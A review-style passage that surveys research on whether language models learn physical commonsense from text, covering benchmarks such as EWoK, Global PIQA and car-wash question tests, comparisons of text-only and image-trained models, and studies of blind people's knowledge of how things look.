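Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, designed a stricter check on wording. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns either left or right. After a left turn the piano is on his right, and after a right turn it is on his left. With C₁ and C₂ for the two contexts and T₁ and T₂ for the sentences that fit them, a model gets full marks if

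p(T₁ | C₁) > p(T₁ | C₂) and p(T₂ | C₂) > p(T₂ | C₁)

A model gets half a mark if only one of these is true, so guessing scores 50% on average. Because each comparison is between two probabilities for the same sentence, a model gains nothing from having often read that pianos are on people's right.

The twenty text models tested had between 1.3 billion and 70 billion parameters. The best, a 40-billion-parameter version of Falcon, scored 80%, compared with 95% for people. Fewer than half of the test's 4,374 items concern objects, materials or space, and the rest mostly involve people and their relationships. The models did best on social interactions, averaging 86%, and worst on spatial relations, averaging 62%. On spatial relations, the best model scored 75% and people scored 96%.

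Ivanova and colleagues checked whether the particular objects mattered by making five versions of the test with different names, objects and places. Scores varied by up to seven points for two small models, phi-1.5 and phi-2, and by two points for people. The two models' answers therefore depended partly on details that should make little difference.

The researchers also tested a program that adds up vectors for the words in each sentence and ignores their order. It scored 39%, probably because many items differ only in word order. The models tended to do better on the kinds of item where this program did better, which suggests that word associations helped them, though such associations can't account for a score of 80%.

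Phi-1.5 did better than people on a set of 75 items about how objects move. Its developers had trained it largely on text written by other language models, and Ivanova and colleagues suggest that this may explain its unusual results. The model may have done well on these items because textbook-style explanations in that text stated physical facts that people leave out of ordinary writing.

EWoK also has some protection against memorisation. Users must accept terms before downloading the items, and must report any training on them. This makes accidental copying less likely, but it doesn't prevent someone from posting the items elsewhere.

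Nearly all the models did better when the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned than when they asked the models directly which context fitted. A wrong answer to a direct question is therefore weak evidence that a model of this generation lacked the knowledge.

### Everyday knowledge in 141 language varieties

More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries contributed to *Global PIQA*, which has two parts. For the local part, speakers of 136 language varieties each wrote or checked 100 two-choice questions in their own language. About 60% of these questions are about things like local foods and customs, and some of the questions in this part go beyond physical commonsense. The shared part has 103 four-choice questions about objects, space, time and counting, which native speakers checked in 131 varieties.

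The strongest commercial models averaged over 90% on both parts. The models tested from the major American developers, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accept images, so their scores are weak evidence of what a model can learn from text alone. They also reasoned before answering, within set limits. Among models that anyone can download, Gemma 4 31B did best, with 82.4% on the shared questions and 84.9% on the local ones.

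Scores differ widely between languages, which the averages don't show. On the shared questions, Gemma 4 scored 88.1% in European languages and 60.5% in those of sub-Saharan Africa. The table shows the best score any model achieved in some of the hardest languages.

| Language | Local questions (%) | Shared questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau Malagasy | 76 | 95 |
| Lingala | 72 | 92 |
| Urhobo | 89 | 66 |
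| Isoko | 96 | 60 |
| Idoma | 75 | 37 |
| Ekpeye | 65 | 33 |
| Guessing | 50 | 25 |

The shared questions require the same physical knowledge in every language. If a model answers them correctly in English but not in Ekpeye, it has the knowledge but can't use it in Ekpeye. Translation quality may also have affected the scores. Native speakers had to change an average of 274 characters per question in the machine translations into Ekpeye, compared with 25 across all languages. The researchers dropped one question about sugar because at least 25 of the languages use the same verb for "melt" and "dissolve".

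Lingala and Plateau Malagasy show the opposite pattern. The best models could use these languages well but did much worse on questions about local life. The gap widens after correcting for guessing. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses the rest at random, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4 with four options and k + (1 − k)/2 with two. For Lingala, k is about 89% on the shared questions and 44% on the local ones.

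*Global PIQA* notes that such local knowledge is often familiar to everyone in a community but undocumented on the web. The results for Lingala and Malagasy are what one would expect if models depend on text that explains everyday procedures. They are only suggestive, because each language has only 100 local questions and their difficulty varies between languages.

### Whether to walk to the car wash

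In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They have to drive, because the car must be there, but all four chatbots in the original post recommended walking.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that answering "drive" is not good evidence of reasoning either, because a model might tend to answer "drive" whatever the errand. So they wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by only a few words. In one pair, the object changes from a couch to a lamp, which is light enough to carry, and this reverses the best answer. They kept a pair only if at least four of five people agreed on the answer to each version.

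They scored each model by

S = p(A) − p(R)

where p(A) is how often the model chooses the option that meets the requirement when the requirement applies, and p(R) is how often it chooses that option when the requirement has been removed. A model that always said "drive" would score zero. The table gives these figures as percentages for seven of the ten models. The last column covers the 16 questions most like the car wash, in which something has to be at the destination.

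| Model | Accepts | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | S | Right on car-wash type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Text | 96 | 12 | 84 | 85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Text and images | 99 | 17 | 83 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Text and images | 100 | 18 | 82 | 100 |
| Qwen3-32B | Text | 90 | 25 | 65 | 60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Text | 87 | 24 | 64 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 | Text and images | 92 | 31 | 61 | 47 |
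| Llama 4 Scout | Text and images | 80 | 39 | 41 | 28 |
| People | – | 96 | 10 | 87 | – |

The figure for people is probably too high, because the same people's ratings determined which questions to keep. The paired questions still reveal errors that the original question alone would not. Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time the requirement applied, but in 18% of cases without the requirement, it answered as if there were one.

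The results of the models that accept only text span most of the range. DeepSeek R1 outperformed all four models in the table that accept images, and Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B outperformed two of them. This shows that a model can do well on such questions without accepting images, but it doesn't measure the effect of images, because the models differ in many other ways.

Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven downloadable models favoured walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, for comparison. All seven models favoured walking to the car wash less as the distance grew, much as they did for the coffee shop. The need for the car shifted the balance towards driving, but the models didn't treat it as decisive, or the distance would have made no difference. Six of them began to favour driving to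 the car wash only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The models had to answer at once, so the experiment doesn't show what they would do after reasoning.

The evidence on whether reasoning helps is inconclusive. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did well on the pairs. But it answered only 57.8% of the car-wash questions correctly in an earlier, less carefully controlled set by the same researchers. Telling four models to think step by step changed S by at most about one point. Some of these models reason by default, and the researchers did not vary how much the models reasoned.

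Memorising the viral question could raise a model's score when the requirement applies, but not on the altered versions, which a model that had simply learned to say "drive" would get wrong.

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) report much lower scores on 1,145 impossible tasks, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Each task includes irrelevant numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined the task 54.8% of the time. The researchers had selected and rewritten the tasks to make a model fail, so the scores don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. The test included no possible tasks, so a model that found fault with everything could have scored 100%.

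Wu and colleagues argue that the models had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it. When they asked four models about the same facts without the misleading details, over 90% of the answers were right. But they asked only about cases where the model had mentioned the problem and gone ahead anyway, which made up 16% of DeepSeek R1's original answers. In another 60%, R1 never mentioned the problem, and the experiment doesn't show whether it had the knowledge in those cases.

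## Comparisons of models trained with and without images

A researcher could test whether images supply what text leaves out by training two copies of the same model on the same sentences and giving only one copy the matching photographs. Both copies would answer the same questions in words, such as what colour most bananas are. If their scores differed by more than chance would explain, the photographs would be the reason.

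Few real experiments come close to this. Published comparisons usually have at least one of these problems:

- Models trained on images also read captions, which differ from ordinary text and may mention visible properties more often.
- Further training on captions and images can make a model worse at things it could already do, which researchers call forgetting.
- The models differ in size, in the amount of training data or in the training task.
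- A model that normally receives an image with each sentence may work badly when the image is missing.
- The answers to the test may come from the same photographs that one of the models trained on.

A third model, trained on the captions without the photographs, deals with the first problem. It splits the total gain into two parts:

gain from caption text = score with captions only − score with ordinary text

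gain from images = score with captions and images − score with captions only

### CLIP and the colours in CoDa

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns to match photographs with their captions. It has separate parts for images and text, so Paik and colleagues could compare its text part with text-only models on the colours in CoDa. CLIP doesn't learn to predict words, so it couldn't be tested by filling a gap in a sentence. They instead used trained probes for all the models, and tested the probes on just over 100 new objects.

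The table shows agreement with people's ratings, averaged over two measures of rank correlation and multiplied by 100.

| Objects used to train the probe | GPT-2 | RoBERTa | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 40.7 | 42.7 | 45.5 |
| 311 | 54.0 | 54.9 | 63.9 |

CLIP's lead over RoBERTa grew from about 3 points to 9 as the probes received more training data. CLIP's probe needed 165 objects to reach an accuracy that the other two probes did not reach with all 311. With the full training set, CLIP's colour distributions were also closer to people's, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.065, about half of RoBERTa's 0.123.

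Paik and colleagues found that typical colours are easier to extract from CLIP than from the other models, and concluded that training on images reduces the effects of reporting bias. But CLIP differs from RoBERTa in its text and training task as well as in its use of images. To match a photograph of a red bus with the right caption, a model has to encode the word "red", whereas a model that predicts words can often do well without doing so. They did not test a model trained on captions alone, so they couldn't separate the effects of these differences.

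They also point out that seeing colours is different from knowing what they mean. A model could learn from photographs that bananas are green, yellow or brown without learning which ones are ripe.

### Oscar and BERT

In the paper that compared colours in Visual Genome with those in Wikipedia, Zhang and colleagues also tested BERT against Oscar. Oscar has the same basic design as BERT but was trained on photographs, their captions and tags naming the objects in them. The test covers the colour, shape and material of objects, and which objects occur together. The correct answers come from the labels in Visual Genome.

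Because wording affects scores so much, Zhang and colleagues used prompt tuning. This method replaces the words of a prompt, such as "can be of color", with vectors adjusted to make the model do as well as possible on a set of training objects. The model itself doesn't change. The table shows the results on other objects after tuning. The "distilled" model is a version of BERT trained to imitate Oscar.

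| Property | Measure | BERT | Oscar | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Rank correlation × 100 | 48.0 | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| Colour | Top-1 accuracy (%) | 47.4 | 67.9 | 64.6 |
| Shape | Rank correlation × 100 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 50.5 |
| Shape | Top-1 accuracy (%) | 76.1 | 81.3 | 82.8 |
| Material | Rank correlation × 100 | 41.2 | 45.3 | 45.4 |
| Material | Top-1 accuracy (%) | 45.2 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
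| Co-occurrence | Rank correlation × 100 | 11.3 | 12.7 | 13.0 |

Oscar clearly led on colour and material. Its lead on shape was about five points, or roughly seven of about 140 test objects, so it could be due to chance.

Tuning the prompts made more difference than training with images. Before tuning, BERT chose the right shape for only 6.7% of objects. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to reporting bias, because Wikipedia mentions shapes less often than colours or materials. But tuning raised the score to 76.1% without giving BERT any new text about the test objects. Either BERT already had much of the information, or it learned from tuning that some shapes are far more common than others. Either way, the original score is poor evidence about what is missing from Wikipedia.

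The size of Oscar's lead also depended on the method. When Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on the models' internal vectors, the gap in rank correlation for colour fell from 10.1 points to 4.5. For co-occurrence, the classifier raised both models' scores to almost the same level, 31.2 for Oscar and 30.2 for BERT. Photographs show directly which objects occur together, so the similar scores suggest that BERT had learned most of these associations from text. This fits Le and colleagues' finding that text can predict the hidden objects in photographs.

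CLIP scored about the same as Oscar with the classifier. This comparison is useful because Oscar's training data included Visual Genome, which might have given Oscar an unfair advantage, but CLIP's data had no connection with Visual Genome.

BERT and Oscar did about equally well at comparing sizes. Zhang and colleagues sorted nouns into five groups, from tiny things such as pills to huge ones such as mountains, and had the models complete sentences saying that one thing is larger or smaller than another. BERT scored 80.0% on "larger" and 67.1% on "smaller", and Oscar scored 79.5% and 67.7%. Both models did worse after tuning, but their scores remained about equal.

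Zhang and colleagues also conclude that larger models don't do better and that performance depends mainly on the data. But they compared only two sizes of each model, and the colour scores they list for the larger BERT are identical before and after tuning, which suggests an error or a failed run. Liu and colleagues found gains in much larger text-only models, which is better evidence about the effect of size.

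### Captions without photographs

Three groups of researchers trained a version of BERT on captions alone and compared it with models that had images as well.

Zhang and colleagues trained theirs, CaptionBERT, from scratch on text that Oscar had also used. It consisted of captions and of questions about photographs.

Yang and Silberer (2022), in *Are Visual-Linguistic Models Commonsense Knowledge Bases?*, trained the ordinary BERT further on image captions from the web. They compared it with UNITER and ViLBERT, which also started from BERT and were trained on the same captions, but with the images. Their test has 13,259 questions, each with three answers to choose from. In one question, the choices for where a document folder is likely to be are a file drawer, a Madagascar jungle and minerals. A program hides each word of the question in turn and selects the answer that makes the hidden words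 easiest for the model to predict.

Singh, Qasemi and Chen (2023), in *VIPHY*, trained a BERT on about four million captions. They tested it on colours, relative sizes and relative heights, such as whether a monitor is above a table in an office. They extracted the answers automatically from photographs and trained a simple classifier on each model's internal vectors.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. For *VIPHY*, the last column gives the best of four models trained on images.

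| Test | Property | Ordinary BERT | Captions only | Captions and images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Colour | 41.8 | 70.0 | 59.8 (Oscar) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Shape | 64.3 | 91.4 | 89.3 (Oscar) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Material | 55.3 | 54.6 | 74.6 (Oscar) |
| Yang and Silberer | Parts of things | 62.8 | 68.4 | 70.9 (UNITER) |
| Yang and Silberer | Usual place | 52.4 | 63.7 | 61.5 (UNITER) |
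| *VIPHY* | Colour | 66.9 | 70.5 | 80.0 (CLIP) |
| *VIPHY* | Size | 78.4 | 83.7 | 82.7 (FLAVA) |
| *VIPHY* | Relative height | 67.3 | 69.9 | 65.8 (ViLT) |

The scores from Zhang and colleagues differ from those in the previous table because these models used fixed prompts, and an answer counted as right if any prompt produced it.

In five of the eight rows, the model trained only on captions did better than the one also trained on images. Captions alone gave about 70% of the total gain for parts of things, about a quarter for colour in *VIPHY*, and none for material.

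Yang and Silberer's comparison is the closest to the ideal experiment, because all their models started from the same BERT and used the same captions. They conclude that images are crucial for some kinds of knowledge, but the evidence for this is weak. UNITER beat the caption-only model by 2.5 points on parts of things, but ViLBERT, which was trained on the same images, was 4.5 points behind it. On usual places, both image-trained models were slightly behind the caption-only model.

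The same experiment shows that most of the forgetting came from training on millions of captions. On questions about categories, such as whether recruiting is a way to enlist, BERT scored 71.2% originally and 62.0% after further training on captions alone, while UNITER, which was also trained on images, scored 59.8%. On opposites, the scores were 80.1%, 66.6% and 71.3%, so the images may even have reduced the loss there. Comparing only BERT and UNITER could have led researchers to attribute the forgetting to the images.

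The results for colour conflict. CaptionBERT beat Oscar by ten points when the answers came from Visual Genome. But when Zhang and colleagues compared the models with people's ratings in CoDa, Oscar did better than CaptionBERT, and both did better than BERT. They conclude that the kind of text and the images both matter. CaptionBERT's lead on the Visual Genome test could partly reflect its training text, some of which came from GQA, a set of questions generated from Visual Genome's labels. CoDa has no such connection, so it is probably the fairer test.

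In *VIPHY*, the strongest evidence that training with images helps is CLIP's lead of 9.5 points over the caption-only model. Images can't fully explain that lead, because two other models trained with images, VisualBERT and ViLT, did worse than the caption-only model on colour. CLIP also had different and far more extensive training data.

Another vision-language model produced *VIPHY*'s colour labels by answering questions about parts of photographs. This could favour models trained in a similar way. However, the labels seem reliable for familiar things. For 97% of the 432 objects that are also in CoDa, *VIPHY*'s typical colours included the top colour in people's ratings.

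The errors in *VIPHY* are also consistent with reporting bias. BERT did badly on food, animals and natural things, whose colours people seldom need to mention, while text-only models did well on vehicles and electronics. CLIP did well on food, which suggests that its training supplied something ordinary text lacked, but doesn't show whether that came from the images or the captions.

Material is the only property in the table for which captions alone gave no benefit. Images could plausibly help with it, since a photograph can show that an object is wooden even if the caption doesn't mention it. But Oscar started from BERT, while CaptionBERT was trained only on captions, so Oscar's lead may come partly from combining ordinary text with captions. A version of BERT with further training on the same captions would have been a better control.

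Hagström and Johansson did include such controls. They trained one BERT further on the text used for LXMERT, an image-trained model, and trained another from scratch on the same text. They tested the models on their questions about colours and on 6,541 visual properties from psychologists' property norms. The further-trained BERT came second of eight models on colours, ahead of VisualBERT and LXMERT, even though LXMERT has about twice as many parameters. On the visual properties, it was almost level with the best image-trained model. They found no significant difference between models trained on images and models trained on the text that goes with images.

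Their result doesn't prove that the images contributed nothing. Scores varied greatly between phrasings, which could hide a small difference. The researchers also had to remove the part of LXMERT that processes images to test it without them, and they accept that this may have harmed its performance.

A 2021 study by Yun and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using probes. According to *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the study compared VisualBERT and VideoBERT with text-only versions on tasks that included questions about physical commonsense. The models trained on images or video did not do significantly better. Hagström and Johansson add that the text-only versions had been trained on captions.

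For models of this size, caption text accounts for most or all of the measured gain on shapes, sizes, parts and places. Photographs probably add to the gain on colour, and perhaps on material, but no experiment has isolated their effect well enough to measure it reliably.

More text about visible things may not always help. Han and colleagues trained five language models with different amounts of such text and asked them a question that depends on understanding why an object seems to keep its colour in different light. The model trained with 25% visual text answered correctly, while those with more answered wrongly. This single example shows only that the relation between the amount of visual text and performance may not be simple.

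### Images without captions, and a model that imitates Oscar

The opposite control would keep ordinary text and add images. Tan and Bansal came close to this in 2020 with a method called vokenization. A program assigns a related image to each word in a text, and the language model learns to predict both the word and its image. For "a dog ran across the road", the program might assign a picture of a dog to "dog" and one of a street to "road". Because the program supplies the images, the model can learn from Wikipedia articles that have no pictures.

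Zhang and colleagues included a model of this kind in their tests.

| Property | BERT: top-1 (%) | With vokenization: top-1 (%) | BERT: rank correlation × 100 | With vokenization: rank correlation × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 41.8 | 51.6 | 47.5 | 47.6 |
| Shape | 64.3 | 72.9 | 48.2 | 49.8 |
| Material | 55.3 | 52.5 | 41.9 | 39.4 |

The images seem to have helped the model choose the most typical colour and shape, but had little effect on how it ranked the other colours. The gain in top-1 accuracy on colour was about 10 points, compared with 28 for training on captions alone. The two models in the table also differ in their training text, because BERT trained on books as well as Wikipedia. The program that assigns the images had itself learned from captioned photographs, so captions influenced the model indirectly. Even so, this is some of the better evidence that images can improve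 a model's knowledge of colours without a change in the kind of text it trains on.

Zhang and colleagues used the distilled model to test whether a text-only model can acquire what an image-trained model has learned. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. They gave BERT captions without images and adjusted it until its probabilities for hidden words matched Oscar's. If Oscar gave "yellow" a probability of 0.6 in a sentence about a banana, BERT learned to do the same, even if the hidden word was "ripe".

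After prompt tuning, the distilled model was within about a point of Oscar on rank correlation for every property, and it equalled Oscar's top-1 accuracy on material. So a model can score about as well without images if it learns to match the word predictions of a model trained with them. But the distilled model was also trained on the captions, and some of its improvement would probably have happened without Oscar. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the knowledge came from images.

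### Learning from 100 million words

Images might matter more when a model has little text. The BabyLM challenge is a competition to train language models on at most 100 million words, which is more than a child hears by the age of 13. In 2024 it had a track for models trained on both images and text. The organisers supplied a dataset with 2.9 million images. Half of its words came from captions and half from sources such as children's stories and speech to children.

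*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reports that none of the eight models entered in the image track did better than the organisers' own example models, known as baselines. The entrants therefore failed to find a better way of using images, but the result does not show that images are useless, because the baselines had also trained on them.

The table compares the best image-trained baseline with two text-only models on tests that use only words. The last column is for *EWoK*, the test of world knowledge in which the same sentence appears in two contexts.

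| Model | Training | Average on text tests | *EWoK* (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo baseline | Text and images | 65.2 | 52.7 |
| LTG-BERT baseline | Text | 64.8 | 51.9 |
| GPT-BERT, the winning entry | Text | 75.7 | 58.4 |
| Guessing | – | – | 50.0 |

The two baselines scored almost the same, although Flamingo was trained on half as much ordinary text. The captions and images may have made up for the missing text, or Flamingo may simply have a better design. GPT-BERT's scores show that improvements in design mattered far more than images.

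On *EWoK*, nearly all the models scored close to chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the training text may not contain the knowledge being tested, or that current designs learn grammar more easily than facts about the world. A test that is too hard for every model can't show whether images help. Mueller and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that models may learn faster with images at first but lose this advantage with longer training.

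*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), the call for papers for the latest challenge, merges the image track into the text tracks and notes that no submission to the image track had outperformed the baselines.

### Larger language models and their image-trained versions

Developers build most recent vision-language models by adding a visual encoder to a trained language model and continuing the training with images. Each vision-language model can therefore be compared with the language model it started from.

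Yang and colleagues tested four such pairs on 1,400 questions about the senses, each with four possible answers. One question asks which fruit has the roughest skin, and another asks whether your elbows are higher or lower than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. The models received no images with the questions.

| Language model | Correct (%) | Image-trained version | Correct (%) | Difference |
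|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 38.3 | LLaVA-1.6 Vicuna 7B | 41.6 | 3.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 43.0 | LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B | 45.6 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 49.4 | Qwen2-VL 7B | 51.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2 72B | 62.3 | Qwen2-VL 72B | 63.9 | 1.6 |

The average gain was 2.3 points. Yang and colleagues describe this as no clear advantage, which is fair for any one pair, but all four image-trained versions scored higher, so a small benefit is plausible. By comparison, Qwen2 72B scored 13 points higher than Qwen2 7B, and people scored 86%. The image-trained versions were also trained on a lot of extra text, such as captions and answers to questions, and the study did not control for this.

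The same researchers also tested whether a model's vectors place a word such as "small" closer to "little" than to "big", and the result was less favourable for images. The image-trained versions did about as well as the language models or worse. BERT scored highest, at 72%, and VisualBERT scored 64%.

Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, studied a different kind of knowledge, namely what category a thing belongs to. They compared seven pairs of models using written descriptions of scenes. A model might read about a dog on a yellow surfboard and then be asked whether there are any mammals in the scene. To get credit, it also had to answer "no" to four similar questions about things that weren't there. The image-trained version did better in six of the seven pairs.

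Qin and colleagues conclude that training with images improved how the models used their knowledge of categories but left the knowledge itself largely unchanged. When asked directly whether a cat is an animal, the two models in most pairs did equally well. Their internal vectors also arranged categories in nearly the same way, with correlations of at least 0.95 within each pair.

Image training includes many questions about scenes, so practice with such questions could explain the improvement even if the images didn't help. When Qin and colleagues removed the descriptions, most of the models did little better than guessing, which rules out memorised answers but not a general benefit from practice. The image-trained model they studied was more often right about categories whose members look alike, such as horses. This pattern was weaker and not statistically significant in its text-only counterpart,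 which suggests that the images mattered.

In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), further training that began with images also raised a language model's accuracy at retrieving information from text, from 37.2% to 69.5% on material unlike its training examples. The task requires no knowledge of physical objects. If image training can improve how a model handles text in general, a higher score on a physical commonsense test doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned new facts about the world.

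Training on images can also make a model worse at handling text. Qin and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found more evidence of harm than of benefit. Molmo, for instance, did worse on general text tests than the Qwen model it came from, although FLAVA scored about eight points higher than a text-only baseline on a set of language tasks. Some developers freeze the language model while they train the visual parts, which prevents these losses but also prevents the images from changing how the model answers text questions.

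The models in these comparisons date from early 2025 or before, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

### Pictures at the time of the test

Image-trained models may have learned more than text-only tests measure. If so, giving them a relevant picture with each question should improve their answers.

Yang and Silberer gave models pictures for words in the questions and possible answers. With the pictures, UNITER's accuracy fell from 70.9% to 63.0% on questions about the parts of things, and from 61.5% to 57.4% on questions about where things are usually found. Poor pictures explain some of the drop, since people judged only 64% of a sample of the pictures to be associated with their words. ViLBERT did better overall with random pictures than with the ones chosen for the question, so it was probably not using their content properly.

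*Enhancing Zero-shot Commonsense Reasoning by Integrating Visual Knowledge via Machine Imagination* (2026) reports a similar problem with pictures that a program generated for each question. Two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, struggled to answer commonsense questions when given these pictures. The researchers suspect that such models attend too much to the picture and too little to the question, but did not test this.

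One of the eight models in Hagström and Johansson's study produced its own visual features from the words of the question. It was the best of the eight on the colours of objects but did worse than most of the others on a longer list of visual properties. Features produced this way may be more useful for colour than for facts such as whether a cherry has a stalk.

*A Failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) introduces a task in which picturing the answer should clearly help. Each item is a short program that draws rectangles and trapeziums. The program lists the coordinates of every line in a random order, and the model has to count the shapes of each kind. The count is easy to see in the finished drawing, but a model given only the coordinates has to work out which lines join and at what angles.

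They compared two language models, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral Nemo, with the vision-language models that developers had built from them. The vision-language models did well when they received the drawing, but no better than the original language models when they received only the program. Probes found no more information about the shapes in their internal vectors than in those of the original models. Image training had taught these models to use pictures, but not to form anything like one from text.

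Singh, He and Linzen then trained a copy of the vision-language model to produce, when given the program, the internal vectors that the original produced when given the drawing. The copy never received the correct counts, but its accuracy on the text version improved, even for drawings more complex than those it had trained on. Images can therefore improve a model's performance on a problem posed in words if the training links the two closely enough. It is not yet clear whether the method would work for ordinary sentences about everyday objects, because a phrase such as "a bowl of fruit" fits many pictures, whereas a drawing program determines its picture exactly.

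## How text-trained models compare with people and with vision models

People born blind know a good deal about how things look, and their knowledge helps show how much language can convey to someone who has never seen. Researchers have also compared language models with sighted people, by asking both to rate words, and with vision models, by examining how each model organizes its internal representations.

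### What people born blind know about animals

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tested 20 adults born blind and two groups of sighted adults. Participants read animal names in Braille or print. They ranked some animals by size and height, and sorted 30 into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour.

For each pair of animals, the researchers counted how many people in each group had put the two in the same pile. The table shows how well the blind and sighted groups' counts agreed. The last column measures how easy each property is to describe. Its values are higher when sighted people labelled their piles with few words and chose the same ones.

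| Property | Rank correlation, blind and sighted | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on colour, where they should have done best if they learned mainly by remembering descriptions such as "elephants are grey". Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that ostriches are birds can infer that they have feathers and wings. Colour is harder to infer this way, because animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

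The blind participants' answers fit this account. Half of them said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe differs most in shape from the other two, most sighted people chose the parrot, but most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird. Blind people were also more likely than sighted people to say that sharks have scales (55% against 20%), which is correct, although the scales are too fine to see easily.

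### Categories or word associations

Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019), in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, replied that word statistics could explain much of what blind people know about how animals look. They used word vectors from programs with no separate step for reasoning about categories. People tended to sort together animals with similar vectors. The vectors, like the blind participants' answers, contained much less information about colour than about shape. They also reflected which animals are related, so blind people could learn from text the categories they use to infer an animal's appearance.

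In their reply, *Inference is key to learning appearance from language* (2019), Kim and colleagues agree that language is probably an important source of knowledge about appearance, but they disagree about how people use it. They argue that a blind person learns that a lion is a mammal and infers that it has fur, whereas on the other account it may be enough that "lion" and "fur" appear in similar contexts. They note that on every property, blind and sighted people agreed more with each other than with the vectors, and that the vectors led to errors no person made, such as attributing feathers to goldfish.

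These correlations can't distinguish between the two accounts, because related animals also appear in similar contexts, so both accounts predict similar piles. Unfamiliar animals would make a better test. In Kim and colleagues' example, anyone told that "florbs" are birds can infer that they have feathers, although the word has no past associations. The goldfish error is also weak evidence about modern language models, which use whole sentences rather than just one fixed vector per word.

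*Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition* (Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis, 2019) connects the dispute to reporting bias. The researchers searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles for colours of the same 30 animals. For 23 of them, the colour mentioned most often was not the typical one, and only a quarter of colour descriptions gave the typical colour. Sighted people can easily name an elephant's colour when asked, but they seldom mention it in conversation, so a blind person who remembered every description might still get it wrong.

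This weakens the argument from colour, which depends on the assumption that people mention what is easy to describe, but it doesn't explain why blind people gave hippos fur. Some of the mismatches may also come from fixed expressions such as "white elephant". Ostarek and colleagues suspect that blind people combine description and inference, since blind people must learn the categories from language too.

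### How blind people know that blue is cold

Colours also have associations, such as blue with cold. In *How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan (2021) looked for these associations in text. They used ratings that Saysani and colleagues had collected from 12 people born blind and 20 sighted people, who placed nine colours on 17 scales, such as cold to hot and unripe to ripe.

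To place a colour on the same scales using word vectors, they subtracted the vector for one end of the scale from the vector for the other, and compared the result with the vector for the colour:

score(blue) = cos(hot − cold, blue)

The cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, with "hot" at (3, 1) and "cold" at (1, 3). Subtracting cold from hot gives (2, −2). If "red" is at (3, 2) and "blue" is at (2, 3), the cosine with this difference is about 0.2 for red and −0.2 for blue, so red is nearer the hot end.

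The scores predicted both sighted and blind people's ratings. With vectors trained on fiction, a one-standard-deviation rise in the score went with a rise of 0.68 standard deviations in sighted people's ratings and 0.46 in blind people's. These vectors predicted the ratings better than vectors trained on transcripts of speech or on a much larger collection of web text. van Paridon and colleagues suggest this may be because fiction contains many expressions such as "turning blue with cold" or "green with jealousy".

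They then removed sentences from the fiction and trained new vectors. Removing every sentence that contained both a colour word and one of the adjectives barely changed the predictions. They also asked 100 students to name things that fit a colour and an adjective together, such as something red and fast. The predictions became much weaker when they removed sentences containing any of the 242 answers with the most agreement. A word such as "banana" can therefore link yellow with ripeness even if no sentence mentions both. They report no comparison with removing the same number of other sentences, so part of the drop could come from having less text.

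These results support the idea that a learner can pick up a connection nobody states. However, many of the associations, such as green with jealousy, are partly conventional, and language is the obvious place to learn conventions. Learning from text that hot embers glow red would be closer to physical commonsense.

### Why blind people are an imperfect comparison

Blind people differ from text-only models because they can touch, hear, smell and move. Someone who has stroked a dog knows what fur is, and can use that to understand a description of a bear. The philosopher John Locke argued that a blind person could learn a statue's shape from a description because they already knew shapes from touch, but could not learn its colour that way. Kim and colleagues accept that knowledge from touch could help explain why their participants did better on shape than on colour.

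*Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* also suggests that handling objects matters. When researchers asked people to express words through silent gestures, blind people gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for objects that people don't usually handle, but not for objects that people do handle.

Blind people can learn texture, shape and weight by touch, so their knowledge of these properties is poor evidence of what text alone can convey. Colour is a fairer comparison because only sight reveals it. Blind people have difficulty with animal colours, but this doesn't set a limit for models, which train on far more language than any person hears. Large text-only models have named the typical colour of most single-colour objects.

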